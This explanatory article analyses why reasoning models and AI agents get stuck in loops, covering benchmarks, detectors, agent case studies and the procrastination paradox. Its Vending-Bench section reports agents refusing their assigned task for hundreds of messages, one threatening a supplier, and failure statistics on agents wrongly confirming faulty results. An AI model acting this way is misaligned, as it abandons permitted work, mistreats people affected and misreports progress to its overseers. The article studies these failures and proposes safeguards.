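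The researchers also compared 50 looping answers with 50 normal ones. Just before a loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually common and received unusually high attention. Duan and colleagues conclude that this attention causes the loop, but this comparison can't show that. A model that can't solve a problem will probably write "Wait" more often whether or not the word contributes to the loop. A stronger test would be to reduce the attention to these words and check whether loops became rarer.

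### A benchmark designed to cause loops

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems written by GPT-5, to measure how easily models loop. Three of its seven tasks involve long exact calculations, such as computing a square root to hundreds of digits. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

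Duan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, the model repeats a sequence of digits for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, it repeats one or more sentences.

At a temperature of 0.6, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of the problems. In their "thinking" modes, which produce a chain of thought before the answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. Nearly all of the commercial models' loops were numerical, and each model had a statement loop on only about 2 of the 700 problems. Neither looped on any of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, while the Qwen model looped on two.

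The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the commercial models ran with their makers' default settings and the open models with settings the researchers chose. A commercial service may also show only a summary of the chain of thought, which would hide some loops. Still, the gap is large. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both from 2025, so newer models may do better.

The design of LoopBench also makes its rates hard to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to calculate the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a model that follows the instructions will write 700 zeros, which could count as a numerical loop. Duan and colleagues say they capped the required precision at 500 digits so that their rule would separate long calculations from loops, but this example exceeds the cap.

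Two of the other examples have no solution. One is to find a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and apart from the start and the goal, the path may not pass through any point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. The coordinate sum starts at 0 and changes by 1 with each move, so it can't reach 36 without passing through 3.

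In the other, sixteen logicians stand in a four-by-four grid. Each can see every number in their row except their own and knows that the row adds up to 50, so they could work out their own number immediately by subtraction. Yet a premise of the puzzle is that nobody knows their number for the first 35 rounds.

Both puzzles are impossible, and the right response is to explain why. A model that doesn't see this may keep trying new approaches indefinitely. Duan and colleagues similarly describe statement loops as what happens when a model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. LoopBench may therefore partly measure how well a model recognises that it should give up. A 62% loop rate on such problems is weak evidence of how often the same model would loop in ordinary use.

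### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and size. The disagreement mostly disappears when the two kinds of loop and the different model families are separated. These are the LoopBench results at temperature 0.6 for two families that come in several sizes:

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops | Total |
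|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

Statement loops, the kind Pipis and colleagues describe in their examples, become rarer as models get larger in both families. Numerical loops show no such trend, and in the Qwen3 family they become more common. Larger models may be more likely to write out hundreds of digits when told to, which would give them more opportunities to loop and also produce more correct answers that look like loops.

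Looping rates differ more between families than within them. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distilling a later version of R1 into Qwen3 looped on 15% of the problems, while the 32-billion-parameter model in the first family looped on 50%. Someone who compares models from many families could easily miss the effect of size, because differences in training obscure it. Pipis and colleagues mostly compared models within a family, which isolates size better.

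Loop rates also depend on the settings. Pipis and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen looped in 37% of its AIME answers. Duan and colleagues found a rate of only 10% on AIME 2025, even at a temperature of 0.1. They used a different definition of looping and fewer problems, but they also applied a mild repetition penalty, which is common in practice. Some of the highest published loop rates may therefore come from settings that few people would use.

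Temperature also affects the two kinds of loop differently. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 reduced statement loops in the 7-billion-parameter model from 61% of LoopBench problems to 4%, but numerical loops only from 31% to 15%. The same change increased numerical loops in Phi-4-reasoning from 20% to 39%. Raising the temperature may therefore do little to prevent loops in long calculations.

### Predicting a loop before it starts

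Since models seem to repeat ideas before they repeat words, software might be able to detect a loop early. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the hidden states of looping text from those of normal text. The classifier scores each sentence as a model writes. The software subtracts a typical score for normal text and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. One odd sentence has little lasting effect, but a series of them pushes the total up. The software flags a loop when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, usually three to five.

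Across eight models, this method predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences before they began. But it also predicted loops in 24% to 34% of the answers that never looped.

This false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if loops were rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers end in a statement loop, and that the detector predicts 76% of these loops with a false-alarm rate of 28%, as it did for one of the models. In 10,000 answers, it would predict 76 of the 100 loops but also raise about 2,770 false alarms, so about 97% of its alarms would be wrong. The false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary questions than on LoopBench, but it would have to be far lower for most of the alarms to be right.

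Whether false alarms matter depends on how the software responds to them. Duan and colleagues interrupted looping models by inserting a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this ended 80% of statement loops when the software waited for the repetition to appear, and 88% when it acted on the early warning. For numerical loops, the success rate ranged from 42% to 80%, depending on the model and how much more text it could write.

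These figures measure only whether the model finished its chain of thought, and a model that stops looping may still give a wrong answer. After a false alarm, the same sentence could also make a model abandon reasoning that was going well. Waiting for exact repetition wastes some tokens but makes this much less likely.

### Changing how models are trained

If errors in learning cause the loops, better training should reduce looping. Pipis and colleagues tested one change to the training in the version of their puzzle with small, persistent errors. In the training walks, after the first visit to the junction, the probability of taking each path already tried fell by 0.1, and the untried paths shared the difference. The network then solved every puzzle at temperature zero and never took the same wrong path twice.

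It is unclear how well this would work in a language model. In the puzzle, a path that has failed once will always fail, so there is no reason to retry it, whereas a mathematician may have good reasons to return to an approach after finding an error in it. Developers would also have to recognise when two differently worded attempts are really the same.

For steps that are hard to learn, Pipis and colleagues suggest finding the places where a student model has trouble predicting its teacher's text and adding short hints there, but they haven't tested this. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had a small amount of reinforcement learning, looped in 45% of its AIME answers at temperature zero, compared with 43% for the version without it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers to practice problems. It might have been expected to discourage loops, because a model that never finishes can't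 give the right answer.

A single reward for the final answer may be too blunt, since it doesn't identify which part of a long chain of thought was useless. *Know When to Stop* (2026) proposes assigning credit to separate segments of the reasoning instead. It lists repetition as a warning sign, along with hedging, abandoning an approach and self-contradiction. It also cites work by Zhou and colleagues on cases where further reasoning changed a correct answer into a wrong one. In over 67% of those cases, the model openly reconsidered its approach before abandoning it.

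A model trained to avoid repetition could still waste time in other ways. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts an answer as a persistent loop only if the text keeps recurring and the model reaches the length limit before finishing. The paper has a separate category for models that reconsider excessively without repeating themselves. Researchers who track only loops might mistake a shift from looping to excessive reconsideration for an improvement.

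### Answer thrashing

Some newer models have a stranger problem. They identify what they are writing as wrong but have trouble stopping. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and discusses it in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which are reports published with the models.

*Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of the later card, describes two examples. In one, the model had worked out that an answer was either 405 or 810 milliwatts but repeatedly wrote 81.0, and complained that it kept writing the wrong number. In the other, it was trying to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" in code but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault".

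These loops differ from the ones Pipis and colleagues studied. The small OpenThinker3 student restated a fact because it couldn't find the next step, whereas here the model had already rejected what it was writing. A system that can recognise a loop therefore can't always leave it, at least not immediately.

Answer thrashing seems to be rare. The summary estimates that it occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts and reports that it was about 70% less frequent in Claude Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6. *Overview*, a companion page, describes it as happening during training, so the figure may not apply to everyday use. In most cases the model recovered and completed its task, but occasionally it returned an empty answer.

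## How AI agents get stuck repeating actions

An agent can get stuck repeating an action even if its model never repeats a sentence. It might send the same command to a database a hundred times and word its reason differently each time. This kind of repetition can start at several points in the agent's cycle of reading its history, choosing an action and receiving a result.

### Where repetition enters an agent's step

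Suppose an agent has to export 8,000 customer orders from a database, using a tool that shows only the first 20 rows of any result. The tool returns 20 rows and the word "success", with no sign that it has cut the result short, so the agent may run the query again to get the rest. Silent failures like this seem to be common. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal.

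The agent may then write a wrong explanation into its notes, such as "The database is still loading, so keep trying." Because notes outlast the context window, the error remains after the original result has dropped out. The agent then has only the note to go on and is unlikely to notice the mistake.

After an agent has tried the same query ten times, that query makes up most of its recent history. Language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so this history can make an eleventh attempt more likely.

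The agent may also lack a stopping rule. If its only instruction is to export all the orders, it has no instruction to stop and report a problem after repeated failures. A limit of three attempts would have ended this loop early. A clearer result from the tool, such as "showing 20 of 8,000 rows", might have prevented the loop by letting the agent know after the first try to look for another way to get the data.

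### A simulated vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how well models could run a simulated vending machine over many months. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders goods by email and sets prices. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, fills the machine and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates how much customers buy from the price, the weather and the day of the week.

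Each of these jobs is easy by itself, but doing them for a long time is difficult. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens. At each step, the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up later. A run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

The results varied widely between runs of the same model. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for a person who played once, for five hours. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well in one run and failed within a few days in the other four. On average, every model stopped making sales before its run ended, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none in roughly the last fifth of its simulated time.

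Most breakdowns began when a supplier emailed an expected delivery date and the agent assumed the goods had arrived by the morning of that date, although they might come later. It told the second agent to fill the machine and got an error because the goods weren't there yet. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents usually looked for a more dramatic explanation.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Whenever it wrote a message without acting, the harness sent a fixed reminder to continue its mission. The agent kept refusing, and the exchange went on for nearly 700 messages. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing actions it was about to take without using the format needed to carry them out.

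Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, before its order arrived, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day with growing threats and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second.

Some agents did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it found that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales. An agent can therefore get out of a very long loop without help, though a company may have to pay for hundreds of messages before it does.

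Backlund and Petersson also tried removing the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. Sales didn't rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting day after day. This fits Seth's idea that a constant need to stay alive pushes a system out of loops, but the support is weak because they did only five runs without the fee, and many agents that paid the fee also got stuck.

### Whether a full context window causes the breakdowns

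An obvious suspect is memory, since an agent that sees only its latest 30,000 tokens might lose track of what it has ordered. Backlund and Petersson checked this by comparing the day on which each model's memory filled up with the day on which it stopped selling:

| Model | Average final worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
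| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.167, and the researchers conclude that growing input can't be the whole explanation. But without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation rises to about 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical, so its entry may come from a single run.

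Even a correlation of 0.81 between the day a model's memory fills up and the day it stops selling wouldn't show that full memory causes breakdowns. A model that writes more each day fills its memory in fewer simulated days, and it also has more chances per day to make a mistake it can't recover from. The gap between those two days is better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory was full.

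More memory didn't help. GPT-4o mini did best with 10,000 tokens of history, worse with 30,000, and worst with 60,000. Breakdowns typically began when the agent misread a delivery date that was still in its memory.

### How newer models do

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, now runs a harder version of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and ranks models by the money they have at the end. It adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to the *Vending-Bench 2* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

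In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average of $15,515, again from a starting balance of $500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Claude Opus 5 had made $11,182, so a newer model doesn't always do better.

None of GPT-6 Astra's five runs can have collapsed as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did, although an average could hide such a run. The leaderboard lists a margin of only $1,074 either way for GPT-6 Astra. If one of the five runs had ended at $500, the standard error of the average would have been at least $3,750, and the standard deviation larger still. The listed margin is too small for such a collapse, whichever of the two it represents.

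Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra earned. The shortfall doesn't have to come from loops, since a model can also lose money steadily through bad decisions. In Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Andon Labs says an earlier model, GPT-5.1, did poorly because it trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one that had gone out of business and bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. The final balance also doesn't show how much time a model spent in loops that it later escaped.

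### How earlier errors make later ones more likely

A long task is hard even for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p to the power of t. The number of steps, H, that it can complete with probability s is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A small improvement in accuracy per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. At 99% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693.

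This calculation assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with a job that requires no planning. The model receives a list that assigns each of its common words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "river" is −40, the total after both is −23.

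Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best of the first group, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The models also became less accurate as they went along. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous answer, so mistakes carried over from earlier turns don't explain the decline.

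Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations: the history might have become too long, or the mistakes in it might have led to more. To tell these apart, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the history stayed the same length.

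The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model that predicts likely text tends to follow a record of wrong answers with another wrong answer. Making models larger reduced the problems caused by a long history but didn't reduce self-conditioning.

Reasoning models did much better. When the Qwen3 models wrote a chain of thought before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The set-up also deleted earlier chains of thought, and the models worked out each new turn without referring back to their old answers.

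This is good news for agents, but reasoning models can still get stuck in loops. The o3-mini agent that failed to use its tools for 1,300 messages was one. They can also get stuck within one long chain of thought, where the earlier text is still present.

Sinha and colleagues tried two remedies for models that weren't using this kind of reasoning. Showing the models only their most recent turns helped considerably. That works for a running total, because everything before the latest answer is irrelevant, but an agent that forgot its failed attempts might repeat them. Telling the models to check their previous answers before continuing helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up their context windows and accuracy later fell sharply. The researchers also gave this instruction to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during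 the check.

Self-conditioning is broader than looping. A model that adds a different wrong number on every turn is conditioning on its errors without returning to an earlier state. The two overlap when an agent keeps repeating a mistaken action, such as searching a cupboard it has already searched.

### How often loops are the cause

To find out how often loops make agents fail, someone has to read many records and classify what went wrong. Vivid breakdowns like the email to the FBI don't show how common such failures are.

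The most widely used scheme is MAST, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025 for systems in which several language-model agents work together. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the share of each type of failure, including these:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Repeating completed steps without progress | 15.7% |
| Ignoring the task's instructions | 11.8% |
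| Wrongly confirming a faulty result | 9.1% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Stopping before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| Restarting the conversation for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |

Repetition is the most common type of failure, but it accounts for less than a sixth of the total. Stopping too early and wrongly confirming a faulty result together account for about as much. In those cases the agent finishes, and the problem may go unnoticed until someone uses the work.

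*Think Locally, Explain Globally* presents the shares as results for its own agents, but they match the figures in the original Berkeley study, so they are probably not an independent measurement.

Sinha and colleagues arrived at higher numbers. They searched annotated records of failed runs for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The share was 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. These figures include agents that misjudged their own progress or blamed a failure on the wrong cause, so the share of actual loops is probably lower. They also warn that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

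The difference between the tasks makes sense because an agent in ALFWorld often has to search a house for an object, and it will go back to the same places if it doesn't keep track of where it has looked. On a GAIA question, an agent has more ways to go wrong without repeating anything, such as misreading a web page.

A failed run that contains a loop might have failed anyway. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in more than half of both its successful and its failed runs (71% and 59%, apparently in that order). If successful runs contain at least as much repetition as failed ones, a repeated step in a failed run is little evidence that the repetition caused the failure. The paper suggests that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem.

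Studies that look only at failures can't make this comparison. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, classifies only conversations that led to a wrong answer. It allows several labels per conversation because failures often have several interacting causes. An agent might start from a false assumption, repeat a useless search because of it, and then report success. Someone who had to choose one cause could justify any of the three.

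The choice also depends on the judge. *MAESTRO* had several language models classify the failures using the same final responses, correct answers and definitions. Their classifications sometimes differed in the details, so differences of a few percentage points between failure types may mean very little.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) took a different approach, with a close reading of 900 agent runs. It describes four recurring patterns:

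- Agents act before they look, for example by guessing how a database is organised.
- They replace a missing item with a plausible alternative without being asked to.
- Irrelevant data in the context leads them to wrong conclusions.
- Their execution becomes unreliable under pressure, with badly formed commands, loops and uneven recovery from errors.

Loops are only one part of the last pattern.

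None of these studies gives a rate that would apply to every agent, and most of the models they cover are no longer the strongest available. In all of them, looping is a regular cause of failure, but most failures have other causes. Eliminating every loop would therefore leave most failures in place, perhaps more than the percentages suggest, because some agents that stopped looping would fail in another way.

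### One company's repeated query

In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, Armin Catovic (2026) describes a loop in a working business system. His company, Funnel, has an internal agent that answers questions about the company's finances and customers. Funnel randomly assigned each new task to either GLM-5.2, whose weights are publicly available, or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

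GLM-5.2 responded more than twice as fast as Claude Opus 4.8, averaging 7.8 seconds per call against 18.1. But it used its tools about 19 times per task, compared with 11, and took 14% longer to finish. In two runs it executed the same database query 113 and 254 times, even though the query succeeded every time. In one of these runs, the model was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview, and it never recognised that limit.

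The set-up had other flaws. Some of the saved instructions referred to tables and fields that didn't exist, the descriptions of some tools were ambiguous, and nothing prevented repeated calls. Claude Opus 4.8 worked around most of these problems. Catovic still puts much of the blame on the harness, and the company later used another GLM model, GLM-5.3.

This is one company's experience, and Catovic doesn't give the number of tasks, so we can't calculate how often such loops occurred. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two models fairer than in most anecdotes, and the result suggests that a better model can sometimes compensate for a poor harness. A harness that looks only for error messages would miss loops like this one, since all 254 queries came back without an error.

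### Loops between models

Two agents can get stuck together even if each responds sensibly to the other. Suppose one agent writes a program and another tests it. The program needs a settings file that only the tester can edit, but neither agent has this information. The tester reports that the program fails, the programmer changes the code and sends it back, and the tester reports another failure. They keep repeating these steps because neither agent is responsible for deciding that the arrangement isn't working.

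A detector that monitors only the programmer agent may miss the loop, because the code is different every time. It has to monitor the whole exchange, or the result the agents are supposed to produce together.

In 2023, Guohao Li and colleagues reported a simpler kind of loop in CAMEL, a system in which one model gives instructions and another carries them out. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye. Sometimes the models wrote that they were stuck in a loop but still couldn't end it. The researchers limited each conversation to 40 messages.

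Models can also settle into a recurring state when they have no task. For its system card on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other with few or no instructions. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence, and then usually to gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, many conversations consisted largely of short mystical phrases, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points.

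This probably happens because each copy's reply becomes the other's input, so a slight tendency to agree warmly or become more abstract can grow with every exchange. A human might change the subject, but a second copy of the same model has the same tendencies.

These conversations had no task, so the models weren't failing at one. But Anthropic also saw the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role. Two agents that keep exchanging messages after finishing a job also have no task, so a harness should end the conversation once the work is complete.

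### Building a simple loop detector

Catovic recommends that developers detect repeated calls, limit how much an agent can do, and make it clear whether a tool has returned a complete result. A basic version of the first two needs only a few rules:

1. After each step, the harness stores the action and its result, leaving out details such as the time of day that change on every call.
2. If the same action has produced the same result three times in the last ten steps, the harness adds a warning to the history and tells the agent to try something else or report a problem.
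3. If the agent does it again anyway, the harness stops the run and starts a new one from a short summary.
4. Whatever else happens, the harness stops after 200 steps and calls a person.

If the results were identical, this detector would have triggered a warning after the third query at Funnel, and the agent would never have reached the 254th. It also catches short cycles. If an agent alternates between two actions, the warning comes at step five, when the first action occurs for the third time. A cycle of four actions triggers it at step nine. A cycle of five actions does not trigger it, because the first action recurs at steps six and eleven, and by step eleven its first occurrence has dropped out of the ten-step window. A longer window would catch this cycle but would also cause more false alarms.

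The detector also has to record messages that contain no action. Otherwise it would have missed the o3-mini agent, which wrote almost the same sentence hundreds of times without using a tool.

The detector can raise a false alarm when an agent is right to wait. Suppose an agent starts a job that takes 20 minutes and checks every minute whether it has finished. The first three checks return "still running", so the detector warns the agent to try something else. If the agent checks again, the harness will restart it, and the new run might start the whole job a second time.

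The harness can avoid this by offering a separate action for waiting. The agent specifies the job and a deadline, perhaps 40 minutes, and the harness checks on the job, calling the model again only when the job has finished or the deadline has passed. This also saves 20 calls to the model. Alternatively, the tool could report how much of the job is complete, so that each check returns something new. The detector must then keep that number when it strips out irrelevant details.

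The detector would have missed Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily emails to its supplier, because the threats, deadlines and supplier's replies kept changing, so no action and result ever matched exactly. A harness could use another model to judge whether the recent actions amount to the same attempt. But that might also flag an agent that sends similar enquiries to 30 different suppliers, which is a reasonable way to find a good price.

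An agent's progress is often easier to check than its wording. In the vending business, the harness could raise an alarm if the machine had sold nothing for ten days, whatever the agent had been writing. This one rule would have caught Haiku's emails, Sonnet's refusals and o3-mini's missing tool calls. It is harder to apply to work such as scientific research, where weeks may pass without a measurable result.

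Restarting from a summary removes the long record of errors that can encourage further errors, but the summary may preserve the mistake that started the loop. If Haiku had written "The supplier stole our money" in its summary, the new run would probably have sent another threat, whereas "The goods weren't in stock on the morning of the delivery date" would have given it a reason to check again.

The summary should therefore record what the agent did and observed, but not its explanations. It should include failed attempts so that the new run doesn't repeat them. The new run should begin by checking the current state. If the new run fails at the same point, the obstacle is probably permanent, based on the earlier calculation about restarts, and the harness should call a person.

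## How an agent with a clear goal can still produce nothing useful

The vending machine agents and Funnel's database agent got stuck because their models made mistakes or their tools gave them misleading information. An agent can also get stuck without either problem. Researchers have studied this with idealised agents, which are mathematical descriptions of decision-makers with exactly specified goals. Some have unlimited computing power, so nobody could build them. If an idealised agent produces nothing useful, the cause must be its goal, its beliefs or its rules of reasoning.

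Some of these agents defeat their own aims, which a better reasoner with the same aims would avoid. Others serve their aims very well without being useful to anyone else, and making them more intelligent wouldn't help.

### Thinking for too long

Suppose a purchasing agent has to choose between two suppliers. Supplier A would bring a profit of $100. Supplier B would bring either $60 or $120, and the agent considers both equally likely, so B's expected profit is $90. If the agent has to choose now, it should choose A.

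A detailed analysis would reveal B's true value. Half the time, the agent would switch to B and earn $120. Otherwise, it would stay with A and earn $100. The analysis raises the expected profit from $100 to $110. If it costs $4 in computing time and delay, its net value is $6, so it is worth doing.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the general rule in *Do the Right Thing* (1991): an agent should compute only while the value of the computation is positive. They define this value as the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from the time spent computing. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes one of the book's chapters, lists two cases in which a computation isn't worth doing: the time it takes does more harm than the result does good, or the result can't change the decision. For example, once the agent knows that option B would bring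 $120, it gains nothing by finding out whether option A would bring $95 or $105.

An agent that ignores the cost of thinking may never act. Suppose the first hour of thinking adds $10 to the expected profit, and each further hour adds half as much as the one before. Another hour would always add something, but if each hour costs $2, the agent should stop after three, because the fourth would add only $1.25. By then it would have gained $17.50 and paid $6. After ten hours, it would have gained just under $20 and paid $20, so it would have done slightly better to act immediately.

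Applying the rule to one computation at a time can also make an agent think too little. Suppose B brings $150 if two permits are both available and $40 otherwise, and each permit independently has a one-half chance of being available. Checking one permit can't change the decision, because even if it is available, B's expected profit rises only to $95, which is less than the $100 from the alternative. Checking both gives a one-in-four chance of earning an extra $50, which is worth $12.50 on average. At $3 per check, the two checks cost only $6, but an agent that values each check separately won't make either.

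The rule also seems to lead to a regress. Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the agent might first have to estimate whether that estimate is worth making, and so on. In *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989), Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman used a similar quantity, the expected value of computation, which weighs the resources used in reasoning against the quality of the decision. An agent using this quantity still needs a way to stop estimating.

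The usual answer is that at some level the agent follows a fixed rule without deliberating about it. A designer could give the purchasing agent the rule "think for three hours, then act", or the agent could learn it from earlier decisions. The rule doesn't have to be exact. Stopping after three hours gives the best net gain, $11.50, but stopping after two would still give $11, and stopping after four would give $10.75. An error of an hour costs less than a dollar, so the agent would gain little by thinking harder about when to stop. Working methods take this kind of shortcut. *Metareasoning for planning under uncertainty* reports that earlier researchers avoided the full problem through simplifications and approximations.

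An agent that thinks forever defeats its own aims, even if it doesn't mind delay. Each extra hour of thinking improves the decision it would make, but it achieves nothing if it never decides. How much harm this does depends on the agent's job. A purchasing agent that never decides only loses its company some profit, but one that controls a pressure valve could kill someone by doing nothing.

### Putting off a task forever

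Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, described an agent that stalls in a similar way because it trusts its future self. Its only goal is that it presses a certain button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. At every step, it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, running the same program. By default it presses, but it will wait if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. It reasons as follows:

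1. If the agent waits, its future self will either press the button or find a proof that waiting again is at least as good as pressing.
2. If its future self presses the button, the agent achieves its goal.
3. If its future self finds a proof, the proof must be correct, so some later version will press the button.
4. The agent achieves its goal either way, so waiting is as good as pressing.

So the agent waits. At the next step it reasons the same way and waits again, and no version of it ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

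The error is in step 3, which assumes that whatever the future self can prove is true. Since the future self uses the same proof system, the agent is assuming that its own system never proves anything false. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If a designer adds the assumption as an axiom, the system becomes inconsistent and can prove anything. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true" can also prove the claim itself. The agent's trust in its own proofs therefore lets it prove that waiting to press the button is fine.

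Giving each future version a different proof system doesn't solve the problem if the trust remains complete. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each system in an infinite series proves that the next is sound, the systems can be true only of strange versions of arithmetic that contain extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Roughly, the agent can prove that it will press the button after some number of steps, but that number is larger than any it could count to.

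If the agent uses ordinary set theory without the extra assumption, it can't prove that its future self's proofs are true, so it presses the button. But for the same reason, it can't approve even an obviously safe change to its program if it would have to trust the changed version's proofs. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. One workaround is to start with a strong system that trusts a slightly weaker one, which trusts a weaker one still. But an agent with seven levels of trust can rewrite itself only seven times.

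A more promising workaround allows unlimited rewrites but restricts the trust to claims that, if false, would be shown false by some definite time, such as "the AI never destroys the world". "The agent eventually presses the button" doesn't qualify, because however long the agent has waited, it might still press the button later.

The reasoning is also sound if the agent has a deadline. If it has only 100 steps, the version at the last step can't leave the task to a successor, so it presses the button, and the earlier versions are right to expect this. But they may all wait until the last step, which is risky. If the button has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, it has only a 37% chance of still working at the end. An agent that takes this risk into account will press the button immediately. A step limit in a harness has the same effect only if the agent knows about it. Otherwise, the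 run will end before the agent has pressed the button.

Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, gives the agent a reason not to wait. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99. Fallenstein and Soares also use discounting so that the restricted kind of trust can cover comparisons between plans. At 1% per step, everything after the first thousand steps makes up less than 0.005% of the total possible reward, so the agent can compare two plans very precisely without looking infinitely far ahead. Discounting can't repair an inconsistent proof system, though, because such a system can also prove that 0.99 is greater than 1.

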